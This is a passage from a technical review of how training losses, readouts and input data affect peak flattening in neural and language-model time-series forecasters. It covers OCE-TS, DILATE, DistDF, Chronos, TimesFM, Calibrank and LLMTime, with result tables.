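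OCE-TS also scales the data in a way that affects peaks. In training, it rescales each future stretch using that stretch's own minimum and maximum, so the highest value is always at the top of the range. When forecasting, it converts the output back using the minimum and maximum of the context. The training targets therefore contain no information about whether the next peak will be larger or smaller than the last one, and no forecast can exceed the highest value in the context.

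This scaling may explain part of the improvement. On influenza data, the squared error at 24 steps ahead fell from 2.215 to 0.570, which seems too large a drop to come from the loss alone.

The training labels can flatten peaks too. Wang, Shi and colleagues spread each label over nearby bins with a bell curve, cut off at the ends of the range, instead of marking only the correct bin. With their recommended width of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a label at the top has a mean of 0.99. With a width of 1, the largest they tried, its mean falls to 0.54, so the network would learn a low peak even if the future were certain. They found that this width raised the error.

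The comparison of ordinal with plain cross-entropy is cleaner, because the output layer and scaling could stay the same. The ordinal version had lower errors across six datasets. Accounting for the distance between bins seems to have helped the network learn, although both losses have the same ideal solution.

### Learning the spread of electricity prices

In *Halo*, Cataldo changed three forecasters to predict a spread as well as a central value. TimeXer is a transformer, GCGNet combines a graph network with a variational autoencoder, and CrossLinear has a single convolutional layer. Cataldo replaced the squared error used to train TimeXer and CrossLinear with Seitzer and colleagues' β-NLL, setting $\beta=0.5$, and replaced GCGNet's absolute error with a Laplace likelihood with a learned width.

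The table gives average errors over five electricity markets.

| Model | Squared error, original → learned spread | Absolute error, original → learned spread |
|---|---|---|
| TimeXer | 0.3117 → 0.3037 | 0.2637 → 0.2591 |
| GCGNet | 0.3440 → 0.2873 | 0.2843 → 0.2529 |
| CrossLinear | 0.3095 → 0.2981 | 0.2686 → 0.2580 |

Learning the spread lowered the error in 28 of 30 comparisons. The two exceptions were TimeXer's squared and absolute errors in Germany.

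Each number comes from a single training run, and some of the gains are smaller than the effect of changing the training settings. For Germany, the squared error of TimeXer with a learned spread rose from 0.4514 with the original settings to 0.4790 after retuning. That 6 percent increase is more than twice TimeXer's average gain of 2.6 percent.

GCGNet's gain of 16.5 percent is less likely to be noise, but some of it may come from retuning rather than from the loss. The model normally receives future values of related series, which Cataldo withheld. The published settings may have suited it less well without those values, and Cataldo retuned only the version with a learned spread.

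Cataldo suggests that learning the spread helps here because price volatility changes over time. This fits the earlier argument that a likelihood loss uses noisy data more efficiently by giving volatile periods less weight. A lower average error doesn't establish that the forecast price spikes were taller, since it could also come from better forecasts on calm days.

### CRPS against likelihood in one network

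Wang (2026), in *Noise Titration*, used three losses to train versions of a network called Fern on simulated systems. Fern predicts a Gaussian with correlations between future steps. The losses were CRPS, a likelihood that treats the steps as independent, and a likelihood that includes their correlations. The table gives the forecasts' squared error.

| System and horizon | CRPS | Likelihood, independent steps | Likelihood, correlated steps |
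|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, 64 steps | 0.759 | 4.29 | 1.34 |
| Rössler, 192 steps | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Rössler with changed parameters, 192 steps | 0.068 | 3.16 | 0.086 |
| Double well with changed parameters, 64 steps | 0.598 | 0.556 | 0.624 |

Lorenz and Rössler are deterministic chaotic systems, while the double-well system jumps at random between two preferred levels. In the rows with changed parameters, the equations' constants shift partway through the training data.

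No loss was best in every test. On the ordinary Rössler system at 192 steps, training with CRPS gave almost four times the squared error of training with the simpler likelihood, but once the parameters changed, the simpler likelihood gave more than 40 times the error of CRPS. The ranking also depends on the measure. On the Lorenz system at 192 steps, including correlations lowered the squared error from 14.8 to 11.6 but raised the CRPS from 1.32 to 1.47.

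The version with correlations used four samples per forecast in training and 32 in testing. The other two versions both used eight and 96, so only they can be compared on equal terms. Across the 28 combinations of system and horizon that Wang reports for both, squared error was lower with CRPS training in 21, tied in two and higher in five.

All three losses are minimised by the same mean if the network can learn the true distribution, so a nearly sixfold gap on a deterministic system suggests a difference in how the networks trained. The simpler likelihood may have had the problem Seitzer and colleagues found with the sine wave, where a wide predicted spread weakened the correction of a bad mean. The ablation has no version trained on squared error, so it can't show whether likelihood flattens peaks less than squared error does.

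### A better distribution or easier training?

Regression as classification turns a numerical forecast into a choice among bins. When a forecaster trained this way beats one trained on squared error, it may be because the network learned useful information about the full distribution, or only because cross-entropy made the network easier to train.

OCE-TS forecasts the mean of its predicted distribution, and training on squared error also targets the mean. If OCE-TS has a lower squared error, its predicted mean must be closer to the true one, whether because of easier training, better generalisation or the other changes in the setup. A more accurate mean can restore a predictable peak that the original network missed, but not one whose timing is uncertain.

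Wang, Shi and colleagues offer one explanation for easier training. Under squared error, the gradient from a single outcome grows with the size of the error, so a faulty reading of 500 kW can dominate a training step. Under cross-entropy, the size of the gradient with respect to the network's outputs (before they are converted into probabilities) can't exceed $\sqrt2$, however far away the outcome is. Ordinal cross-entropy adds such gradients over many boundaries, so the total is somewhat sensitive to distance but still limited.

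The theorem on cross-entropy's stability requires a matrix built from the predicted probabilities to have no zero eigenvalues, but the matrix always has one because the probabilities add up to 1. Removing one redundant set of bin parameters would fix this. Even then, the guarantee weakens as the network becomes more confident, so the theorem doesn't show that cross-entropy is always more stable.

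They also tested robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the inputs. On ETTm2, another set of electrical transformer readings, they compared light noise with noise that had twice the signal's power. At 720 steps, squared error rose from 0.420 to 0.440 for DLinear and fell from 0.280 to 0.275 for OCE-TS. The heavier noise barely affected either model, and steady noise in the inputs is a different problem from rare outliers in the training targets.

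Changing the number of bins from 30 to 100 also had little effect on the error. This suggests that the gains may not depend on fine detail in the predicted distribution, though 30 bins are already enough to separate a quiet kiln from a firing one.

A direct test would keep the bins and train the same network on the squared error of its predicted mean. Chernov proves that the absolute error of that mean never exceeds the Wasserstein loss, and suggests training on absolute or squared error as future work. Comparing such a network with one trained on cross-entropy, first on their means and then on their samples, would separate the effect of easier training from the effect of a better distribution.

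### DILATE: scoring shape and timing separately

Some researchers have kept the single forecast curve and changed how the loss compares it with the outcome. In *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria*, Le Guen and Thome (2021) extended DILATE, a loss they had introduced in 2019. They illustrate the problem with squared error using three forecasts of a sudden drop. One misses the drop, another predicts the right shape slightly late, and the third has the right timing but the wrong size. All three have the same squared error, although the last two would give an operator useful warning.

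DILATE first computes the squared gap between every step of the forecast and every step of the outcome. It then considers ways of matching the two curves from beginning to end without going backwards in time. A step in one curve may match several in the other. The dynamic time warping distance is the smallest sum of squared gaps that any such matching can give.

For the kiln, suppose the outcome is 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and the forecast is 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The total squared error is 200 for the mistimed spike but only 80 for a flat line at 2 kW. Dynamic time warping can match one spike to the other and the zeros to zeros, so the error is 0 for the early spike and still 80 for the flat line.

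The best match can switch abruptly when the forecast changes slightly, which makes training difficult. DILATE therefore replaces the minimum over all matches with a smooth version. If the possible costs are $c_1,c_2,\dots$, it uses

$$-\gamma\log\sum_i e^{-c_i/\gamma}$$

where a smaller $\gamma$ brings the result closer to the true minimum. This is the shape term.

The timing term is an average over the same matches, with cheaper matches counting more. If step $i$ of one curve is matched to step $j$ of the other, it adds a charge proportional to $(i-j)^2$. Matching a spike to one an hour away costs 1 unit, and matching it to one two hours away costs 4. The complete loss is

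$$\alpha\times\text{shape term}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{timing term}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

Le Guen and Thome trained several networks on squared error and on DILATE, with ten runs of each. The table shows the averages, and lower is better. The ramp score compares steep rises and falls in the forecast with those in the actual series. Each measure has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a cell.

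| Data and network | Squared error, MSE → DILATE training | Shape error | Timing error | Ramp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, recurrent | 21.2 → 30.3 | 17.8 → 16.1 | 8.27 → 6.59 | 4.84 → 4.80 |
| Road traffic, recurrent | 8.90 → 10.0 | 24.6 → 23.0 | 15.4 → 14.4 | 6.29 → 5.93 |
| Electricity, N-Beats | 24.8 → 25.8 | 15.6 → 15.5 | 4.6 → 4.4 | 13.3 → 13.3 |
| ETTh1, N-Beats | 32.5 → 26.0 | 3.9 → 2.9 | 21.6 → 11.4 | 13.3 → 4.6 |
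| ETTh1, Informer | 28.2 → 32.5 | 4.3 → 3.2 | 21.6 → 19.1 | 5.8 → 4.5 |

With the new loss, the heartbeat forecasts matched the real series more closely in shape and timing, but their squared error rose by 43 percent. The new loss made almost no difference on the electricity data. N-Beats improved on every measure in the table on ETTh1, including the squared error that the other version was trained to minimise, so better training or generalisation must also have contributed to that result.

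The timing term is essential. Training the recurrent network for heartbeats on the shape term alone raised the timing error to 27.2 and the squared error to 75.1.

These scores reflect shape better than average error does, but none directly measures the height of a peak. Training with DILATE also can't make the timing of an unpredictable peak predictable. Suppose the potter fires in one of five equally likely hours, with quiet hours before and after. If the shape term has enough weight, the best single forecast is roughly a full spike in the middle hour, because that minimises the expected timing penalty. This forecast looks realistic, but its spike is in the wrong hour four times out of five, and its expected squared error is twice that of the flat line.

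### Charging more for missed peaks

A simpler approach is to penalize forecasts that are too low more heavily than forecasts that are too high. *Asymmetric Peak-Aware Loss for Peak-Critical Time Series Forecasting* (Hari, Xin and colleagues, 2026) does this and also gives more weight to the peak regions of each forecast window. *A New Loss Function for Enhancing Peak Prediction in Time Series Data* (2025) presents a related loss, with different penalties for forecasts that are too high or too low by more than a threshold.

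Hari and colleagues tested their loss with five network designs, mainly on pedestrian counts in Melbourne and visitor counts at a beach. The loss improved peak detection and accuracy on the highest values but somewhat increased average error, a trade-off that users can adjust.

They measured errors on the top 10 percent and top 1 percent of values, but a forecaster can reduce those errors just by predicting high all the time. In the kiln example, a fourfold weight on firings raised the forecast to 5 kW in every hour, which cut the error in the firing hour from 8 to 5 kW.

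Precision and recall, which they also report, can show this. Recall is the share of real peaks that were forecast, and precision is the share of forecast peaks that happened. If the potter's alarm sounds whenever the forecast exceeds 4 kW, the 5 kW line predicts every firing but gives four false alarms for each one, so its recall is 100 percent and its precision is 20 percent. Hari and colleagues count a forecast peak as correct if it is within a set time of a real one, and they measure timing errors separately.

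Extra weight on peaks need not raise the average error when the peaks are largely predictable. *PACT* (2026) describes a network for estimating storm surges, which are rises in sea level caused by storms. Its ablation compares plain squared error with versions that add a term for extreme values, a term for slopes, or both. At the Battery station in New York, adding both terms improved the overall measures and reduced the typical error on the top 10 percent of peaks from 0.0450 to 0.0408, and on the top 1 percent from 0.0627 to 0.0556.

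Wind and air pressure largely determine a storm surge, so a network that receives weather data has much of the information it needs to predict one. The original network may have missed some of the peaks because it hadn't learned them well, and giving peaks more weight in the loss can correct that.

### Matching the distribution of outcomes

In *DistDF*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) object that squared error treats future steps as independent. They estimated the correlations that remain between future steps once the context is known, and in a road-traffic dataset just over half exceeded 0.1. Accounting for such correlations can make training more efficient, but it wouldn't restore an uncertain peak, because for any fixed set of correlations the best forecast is still the conditional mean.

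Their solution goes further. For each batch of training examples, DistDF joins every context to its real continuation, and then joins the same contexts to the network's forecasts. It computes the means and covariances of both sets and measures the Wasserstein distance between Gaussians with those values. The full loss is

$$\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{MSE}$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}$ is the squared distance and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Forecasts that vary too little have the wrong covariance, so the first term penalises flattening directly. Subich and colleagues' adjusted loss for the weather model GraphCast also charges for missing amplitude.

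In the bell-curve example, the best mean forecast has an amplitude ratio of 0.71. If the forecaster can only multiply the known state by a constant, a constant of 1 minimises the expected squared error, while about 1.37 minimises the distribution term. Using 1.37 raises the amplitude ratio from 0.71 to 0.97 but increases the expected squared error by 13 percent. Mixing the two terms gives a result in between.

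Like any stretched forecast, the result overreacts: on a day when the state is 2, the distribution term favours a forecast of 2.7.

Wang, Pan and colleagues report that DistDF improved several kinds of forecaster across a range of datasets. They also prove that if the distance between the full joint distributions reaches zero, the forecasts have the right distribution for every context. But a network that returns one fixed curve for each context can't reach zero when the future is uncertain. A very flexible one could add the missing variance by tying spikes to irrelevant details of the context, such as small fluctuations in last week's readings. Those spikes could have a realistic size and frequency but be timed no better than random ones.

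## What released time-series models do

Many users of neural forecasters download a pretrained model whose developer has already chosen the training loss, the training data, the network and usually the default readout. These models show how forecasts behave in practice, but the effect of the loss is hard to isolate because so much else differs between them.

### The losses in use

Wan and colleagues looked up the training objectives of nineteen time-series foundation models and found a forecasting loss for fifteen. Only four of the fifteen use something like squared error.

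| Loss | Models | What the loss teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error or similar | TimesFM, TTM, Timer, Time-MoE | the mean |
| Quantile loss | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TiRex, Kairos, YingLong, FlowState | the median and other chosen quantiles |
| Negative log-likelihood | Moirai, Lag-Llama, Toto | a whole distribution |
| Cross-entropy | Chronos | a whole distribution |
| Flow matching | Sundial | a whole distribution, through samples |

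Of the other four models, two are trained to fill in hidden stretches of a series, one is trained without a forecasting loss, and one, TimeGPT, has an undisclosed training loss.

Quantile loss is now the most common choice, and all six of these models include the median among their quantiles. For the kiln that fires in one of five equally likely hours, a perfect model's median would be zero throughout, but its 0.9 quantile would be 10 kW in all five hours. The 0.9 quantile correctly shows that the load could reach 10 kW in any of those hours, but not that it will do so only once.

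A model's name doesn't always identify its loss. The audit lists TimesFM under squared error, based on the 2024 TimesFM paper, but Yao and colleagues tested the newer TimesFM-3, which forecasts quantiles.

### Why Chronos moved to quantile loss

Chronos-Bolt, released in late 2024, replaced both the binned input and the cross-entropy loss of the original Chronos. According to Yu and colleagues, its developers wanted a continuous input that would preserve the distances between values, and they chose quantile loss because it was already common in probabilistic forecasting. They checked both changes on established benchmarks.

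Chronos-Bolt is also up to 250 times faster than the original Chronos and 20 times more memory-efficient, according to *Fast and accurate zero-shot forecasting with Chronos-Bolt and AutoGluon* (2024), an Amazon post republished by HKU SPACE. The post attributes this to patches and direct forecasting, since the original has to generate each sample path one value at a time. These gains did not strictly require a change of loss, because a direct forecaster can also output probabilities over bins, as OCE-TS does.

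Chronos-2 still uses the quantile loss in its latest paper, from October 2026. Ansari and colleagues explain that quantiles don't force the predicted distribution into a fixed shape such as a bell curve.

Ansari and colleagues report that, on a standard benchmark of 100 tasks, the newer models Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt improved on a simple seasonal forecast by an average of 35.5 percent and 26.5 percent, respectively. These scores use a scaled absolute error, so a model can rank first even if it leaves out every peak that has less than a 50 percent chance of occurring.

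### Waves that outlast the forecast

Yu and colleagues were surprised that the original Chronos forecast chaotic systems better than its successor. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but a tiny error in its starting state grows exponentially. The Lyapunov time is the time such an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold.

In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) simulated 135 chaotic systems from 20 starting points each. They gave Chronos 512 values of each series and had it forecast the next 300, which spanned about ten Lyapunov times. The larger versions of Chronos stayed within a set error limit for up to about one Lyapunov time. After that, their forecasts no longer matched the simulated series but still followed a similar pattern.

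Zhang and Gilpin measured this in two ways, neither of which depends on timing. They estimated the correlation dimension of each forecast, which describes how densely its states fill the space around them. A forecast that settles on one value has a dimension of zero, while each chaotic system has a characteristic fractional dimension. Zhang and Gilpin also computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how often the forecast and the real series visit each region.

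N-BEATS, a point forecaster that Zhang and Gilpin trained separately on each series, was the best model on both accuracy and geometry. Training losses other than cross-entropy can therefore also keep the shape of a chaotic series. Their explanation is that a sufficiently accurate forecast automatically has the right geometry.

Zhang and Gilpin's second study, *Context parroting* (2025), compared several pretrained models on the same collection of systems. In the table, accurate time is how long the forecast stays within the error limit, measured in Lyapunov times. The dimension column gives the rank correlation between forecast and true dimensions across systems. The last row is a simple copying rule with no training.

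| Model | Loss | Accurate time | Dimension, correlation with truth | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | cross-entropy | 1.68 | 0.85 | 0.173 |
| Chronos-Bolt | quantile | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.346 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | squared error | 1.07 | 0.58 | 0.345 |
| Time-MoE | squared error | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.354 |
| Copying rule | none | 2.15 | 0.80 | 0.122 |

Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Time-MoE underestimated the oscillations and often converged quickly to the mean. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this partly to the loss. They say squared error makes forecasts regress to the mean at long horizons, while cross-entropy encourages varied samples that follow the system's statistics.

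However, uncertainty explains only part of the flattening. One Lyapunov time ahead, TimesFM's squared error was 0.394 and Chronos's was 0.268, so the context contained information about the coming waves that Chronos used and TimesFM did not. A better model trained on squared error would therefore have forecast taller waves.

The result for Chronos is more surprising because Zhang and Gilpin used the median of its samples when they measured its forecast errors. If sampled waves drift out of step, their median flattens, just as their mean does. If Zhang and Gilpin also used the median to measure the geometry, Chronos's samples must have stayed roughly in step long after the forecast had gone wrong. The full-sized waves would then be a sign of overconfidence about timing, since samples that reflected the real uncertainty in timing would have had a flatter median.

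### Copying from the context

Zhang and Gilpin give another explanation, parroting, which doesn't depend on the loss and which Yu and colleagues also discuss. The copying rule in the table only parrots. It takes the last few values, finds the earlier stretch with the smallest distance from them, and repeats the values that followed that stretch until the forecast is long enough.

They also show how copying relates to averaging. Let $c_j$ be the continuation of the $j$th earlier stretch, and let $w_j$ be a weight that is larger for closer matches. A general forecast from past matches is

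$$\hat y=\sum_j w_j\,c_j,\qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

The forecast is a copy of the best match's continuation if the weights fall off very sharply with distance, and the average of every continuation in the context if they hardly fall off at all.

Suppose five past afternoons at the pottery workshop match today's readings equally well, but the kiln fired at a different hour in each. Copying any one of them gives a full 10 kW spike, while averaging all five gives 2 kW in each of those hours. Copying, like sampling, preserves the height of a peak because it uses only one possible future.

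The first study found evidence that Chronos copies from earlier in its context. Its forecasts were more accurate when the last 30 values closely resembled an earlier stretch, and the link was stronger for Chronos than for N-BEATS. On the Lorenz system, Chronos did well from a starting point with a close match in the context and noticeably worse from one without. But Chronos must do more than copy, because it beat the copying rule when the context was short.

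Copying also has limits for forecasting peaks. A pure copy cannot contain a peak higher than those in the context. When Zhang and Gilpin multiplied their series by a factor that shrank over time, so that past waves were larger than future ones, Chronos became less accurate. Its forecasts were also worse when they started in rarely visited regions, which offer fewer matches.

Chronos's forecasts kept their geometry for a while after they lost accuracy, but the geometry deteriorated in very long forecasts. When Chronos forecast 9,488 steps, over 316 Lyapunov times, the correlation between forecast and true dimensions was only 0.12, compared with 0.72 for the copying rule.

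Zhang and Gilpin suggest that Chronos copies because it is a language model trained with cross-entropy on binned values, so the loss and the copying are hard to separate as causes of full-sized waves. Still, the copying rule's success shows that a forecaster can produce full-sized waves without having learned the right probabilities.

### Stock returns and trading volume

Financial data are a harder test because there may be little in the context to copy. Wan and colleagues assembled hourly data for 1,000 US stocks from 2015 to early 2026. The two targets were the return, which is the logarithm of the ratio of one hour's price to the previous hour's, and the same quantity for trading volume. Pretrained models given the returns produced nearly flat forecasts.

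To isolate the effect of the loss, they trained a small transformer on both targets, using the past 96 hourly values of one stock to predict the next one. They defined amplitude slightly differently from the measure used so far. For each hour, they divided the standard deviation of the forecasts across stocks by that of the outcomes, then averaged the ratios over trading hours. This measures how much forecasts differ between stocks rather than how much one stock's forecast moves over time. They computed the correlation across stocks in the same way.

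| Target and training loss | Amplitude | Correlation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns, squared error | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.00043 |
| Returns, correlation only | 25.3 | 0.124 | 0.42 |
| Returns, Calibrank | 1.84 | 0.126 | 0.0014 |
| Volume, squared error | 0.39 | 0.530 | 3.19 |
| Volume, correlation only | 0.23 | 0.550 | 7.08 |
| Volume, Calibrank | 0.39 | 0.538 | 3.18 |

With the same network and loss, the forecasts' spread was under 3 percent of the real spread for returns and 39 percent for volume. The network flattened returns far more because they are much harder to predict.

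The return forecasts from squared-error training were nevertheless flatter than necessary. Models trained with the other two losses reached a correlation of about 0.125 from the same inputs, so by the amplitude rule, the best mean forecast should have had at least about an eighth of the real spread. That is over four times the spread that squared-error training produced, though it would still have looked almost flat.

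The amplitude rule also suggests why the network didn't learn this. Nearly tripling the correlation, from 0.046 to 0.126, lowers the squared error by only about 1.4 percent when the forecast is scaled optimally in both cases. The squared error varied by about 3 percent between training runs with different random seeds, so an improvement of this size is hard to see in the loss.

### Calibrank, and forecasts 25 times too large

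An investor choosing between stocks needs to know which will do better, so Wan and colleagues also trained the network to maximise the correlation between forecasts and outcomes within each hour. Rescaling the forecasts leaves this correlation unchanged, so the loss does not constrain their size. The return forecasts were 25 times too spread out, with nearly a thousand times the squared error, while the volume forecasts were too small.

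A rough calculation from the squared errors helps explain this difference. The typical variation is about 0.02 for hourly returns and about 2 for the volume changes. Multiplying these values by the amplitudes gives forecasts that vary by about 0.5 in both cases. The network probably produced outputs of a similar size for both targets, with nothing in the loss to adjust them.

Calibrank, Wan and colleagues' own loss, adds squared error to fix the scale:

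$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{MSE}-\lambda\,\overline{\mathrm{corr}}$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{corr}}$ is the average correlation across stocks within an hour, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\lambda=1$, the return forecasts kept the higher correlation and had an amplitude of 1.84. In separate runs with a slightly different loss, $\lambda=0.1$ gave almost the same correlation with an amplitude of 0.875 and about half the squared error.

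The correlation term also measures something that squared error doesn't. Wan and colleagues give a two-series example where the squared error is always 1.40, but the average correlation within a time step ranges from 0.03 to 0.37, depending only on how the forecast for one series relates to the outcome of the other. None of the training objectives in their audit scores a whole group of series together.

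Calibrank raised the correlation for all twelve network designs tested, from an average of 0.062 to 0.123, but squared error also rose by about a third. In a simple trading rule based on forecasts from the study's small transformer, the average return divided by its standard deviation was 0.052 when the model was trained with squared error and 0.170 with a version of Calibrank.

The result is less encouraging for realistic peaks, because an amplitude near 1 with a correlation of 0.126 means the forecasts vary about as much as real returns, but their highs and lows mostly don't match the real ones. With $\lambda=1$, the small transformer's squared error was more than three times that of its nearly flat forecast. Calibrank improved the ranking of the stocks, which helps investors, but a large forecast return is still a poor guide to the size of the actual return.

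### Chronos flattens too

Wan and colleagues also ran Chronos and TimesFM on the 97 test configurations of GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark covering many kinds of series. To estimate how predictable each configuration was, they fitted a set of simpler forecasters and recorded their $R^2$, the share of variance that the forecasts explained. This $R^2$ is a lower bound on predictability, because a better forecaster might explain more.

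Chronos and TimesFM behaved almost identically. The correlation between amplitude and the square root of $R^2$ was 0.88 for Chronos and 0.87 for TimesFM. In the 65 configurations with an $R^2$ of at least 0.30, both models kept about three quarters of the real amplitude. In the six configurations with an $R^2$ below 0.05, both kept less than 6 percent. The median $R^2$ across the benchmark was 0.56, compared with 0.0044 for the stock returns.

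Chronos was trained with cross-entropy and TimesFM with squared error, so the loss can't explain why these forecasts were flat. The likely cause is the readout, which Wan and colleagues describe only as each model's own point forecast. A random sample from a well-calibrated distribution has about the same spread as the outcomes, however unpredictable they are, so an amplitude below 6 percent suggests that the forecasts were a central summary of the distribution, such as the mean or median.

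This also helps explain why Chronos's forecasts of the chaotic systems kept their waves. If most of its samples followed the same copied stretch, their median would too. When a series has no pattern to copy, the samples scatter and their median is flat.

Better input data can raise a forecast's amplitude without any change to the loss or readout. Ansari and colleagues used Chronos-2 to predict river flow at 1,582 sites in Germany. Its median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.15 with past flow alone and 0.68 with weather data added. For a perfectly scaled mean forecast, these scores would correspond to amplitude ratios of about 0.39 and 0.82. Chronos-2's actual ratios may differ, but much of the missing amplitude in the first case must come from the lack of weather data.

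The same thing happened in a retail example. Without information about promotions and holidays, Chronos-2 forecast the general level of sales but missed the fluctuations. With that information, its forecast followed the fluctuations closely.

### Same loss, different results

If the training loss largely determined whether a released model's forecasts kept their shape, models trained with the same loss should behave alike. Zhang and Gilpin tested this indirectly by running the models on four more systems: a turbulent flow, heart recordings, a network of electronic circuits and a set of coupled oscillators. The table gives the KL divergence between forecast and real behaviour, where lower is better.

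| Data | Chronos (cross-entropy) | Chronos-Bolt (quantile) | TimesFM (squared error) | Time-MoE (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| Heart recordings | 0.403 | 0.253 | 0.220 | 0.188 |
| Circuits | 0.630 | 1.710 | 0.383 | 0.816 |
| Oscillators | 0.537 | 3.116 | 4.489 | 0.076 |

On three of the four datasets, at least one model trained on squared error matched the real behaviour better than Chronos did. Chronos was the worst of the four models on the heart recordings, although its results varied widely. On the oscillators, the results of the two squared-error models differed by a factor of almost 60.

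One possible reason for that gap is that Time-MoE processes values one at a time, while TimesFM processes them in patches. TimesFM is also larger, with 500 million parameters to Time-MoE's 200 million. DynaMix, which was trained on chaotic systems, preserved long-term geometry well. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this to its recurrent design, which helps sustain oscillations.

Training data also complicate comparisons between models. Yu and colleagues note that most foundation models are trained on different datasets, and some may have been trained on the test series. In the October 2025 benchmark, Ansari and colleagues list a leakage rate of 28 percent for Moirai-2.0, 8 percent for TimesFM-2.5 and zero for Chronos-2.

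Even Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, the closest pair, differ in more than their loss. A fair test of the loss would require training Chronos-Bolt on cross-entropy, with the same patches, data and direct output, and comparing both its medians and its samples with those of the original.

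## Language models that write forecasts as text

Chronos uses a network design from language modelling, but it was trained on time series and has one token for each bin of values. A general language model, trained mostly on text, can also forecast if a user writes the series out as digits and the model continues them. Its pretraining loss is cross-entropy too, so in principle it can assign separate probabilities to a quiet kiln and a firing.

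### From digits to bins

If every value lies between 0 and 10 and has two decimals, the model can write 1.23 as the digits 1, 2 and 3. The first digit places the value between 1 and 2, the second between 1.2 and 1.3, and the third between 1.23 and 1.24. Each digit selects one of ten narrower bins within the current one, so three digits identify one of 1,000 bins.

The probability of the number is the product of the probabilities of its digits:

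$$p(1.23)=p(1)\times p(2\mid 1)\times p(3\mid 1,2)$$

If a model gives the three digits of a number probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the number's probability is their product, 0.04. Cross-entropy adds the losses on the digits, 0.69 + 0.92 + 1.61 = 3.22, which equals −log 0.04. Minimizing the loss on the digits therefore maximizes the likelihood of the whole number. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, convert this probability into a density by spreading each bin's probability evenly over its width. Here the bin is 0.01 wide, so the density is 0.04/0.01, or 4.

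As with ordinary bins, the loss ignores distance, so an outcome of 2.00 makes 1.99 no better a guess than 9.99.

Choosing the most likely digit at each step doesn't always produce the most likely number. Suppose a model gives 3.00 a probability of 40 percent and each of the ten values 2.00, 2.10, ..., 2.90 a probability of 6 percent. The most likely first digit is 2, with a total probability of 60 percent, so the forecast will be one of the 6 percent values instead of 3.00.

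### LLMTime

Gruver and colleagues called their method LLMTime and applied it mainly to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-2, without any training on time series. For GPT-3 they put spaces between digits, because its tokenizer would otherwise split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630. They also dropped the decimal points and put commas between time steps, so the series 0.123, 1.23, 12.3 became "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0".

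Each extra digit before the comma makes a value about ten times larger. Gruver and colleagues scaled each series so that a chosen percentile, rather than the maximum, equalled 1. The context then contained a few values with an extra digit, which made it easier for the model to forecast values higher than any in the context. Chronos, by contrast, cuts off every value above the top of its range.

Gruver and colleagues credit LLMTime's success to language models' ability to represent several distinct outcomes, together with their bias towards simple and repetitive sequences. The bias towards repetition resembles the copying that Zhang and Gilpin found in Chronos. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, a model can produce a likely next value, 1.0, by copying it from earlier in the sequence, without arithmetic.

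In the test of distinct outcomes, Gruver and colleagues trained a small digit-writing network on 200 draws from each of several distributions, including a mixture and a heavy-tailed one. The network reproduced the distributions as well as or better than a Gaussian mixture and a set of equal bins. This supports the claim that digits can describe such distributions, but the test didn't involve a large language model or a forecast, so it doesn't establish that this ability explains LLMTime's accuracy on real series.

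LLMTime made point forecasts by drawing 20 continuations and taking the median at each time step. Its absolute error was the lowest or second-lowest on each of three benchmark collections. For the kiln, such a median would almost always be zero, even if all 20 samples contained the peak.

Gruver and colleagues found that GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3, with a higher CRPS across eight real series and much poorer calibration on random data. One likely cause was GPT-4's tokenizer, which they couldn't easily force to handle one digit at a time. They also suspected reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. The chat versions of LLaMA-2, which had similar extra training, usually forecast worse than the versions without it. Later training with another objective could therefore distort the distribution that cross-entropy had shaped.

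### Small noise in the context

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters* that these forecasters depend heavily on clean input. GPT-4 continued simple mathematical functions perfectly, but its error rose sharply when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to values between 0 and 1.

They then added three kinds of disturbance to eight real series: random Gaussian noise, fixed shifts and missing values. The table gives the absolute error. The linear model in the last row learned only from the same past values that the language models received.

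| Forecaster | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fixed shifts | Missing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.785 | 0.912 |
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion parameters | 0.721 | 1.031 | 0.897 | 1.000 |
| LLaMA-3, 70 billion parameters | 0.701 | 0.887 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| Linear model | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.711 |

The effect of noise varied a lot between models. Gaussian noise raised the error by 43 percent for the smaller LLaMA-3 and by 5 percent for GPT-4, but slightly lowered it for the smallest LLaMA-2.

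Park and colleagues suggest that writing values as tokens magnifies small differences. For example, a change from 0.500 to 0.499 alters all three decimals, which could hide a repeating pattern. They do not settle the exact mechanism. Longer contexts helped only slightly, and smoothing the input gave mixed results. The linear models remained more accurate.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, searched for small changes to the input that would make the forecast worse. These changes degraded several forecasters, including LLMTime, far more than random noise did.

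### Adding noise on purpose

In *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that added noise can *improve* a language model's forecasts. They make several copies of the context, add different random noise to each, have the model continue every copy and take the median of the results. They use held-out data to choose the amount of noise.

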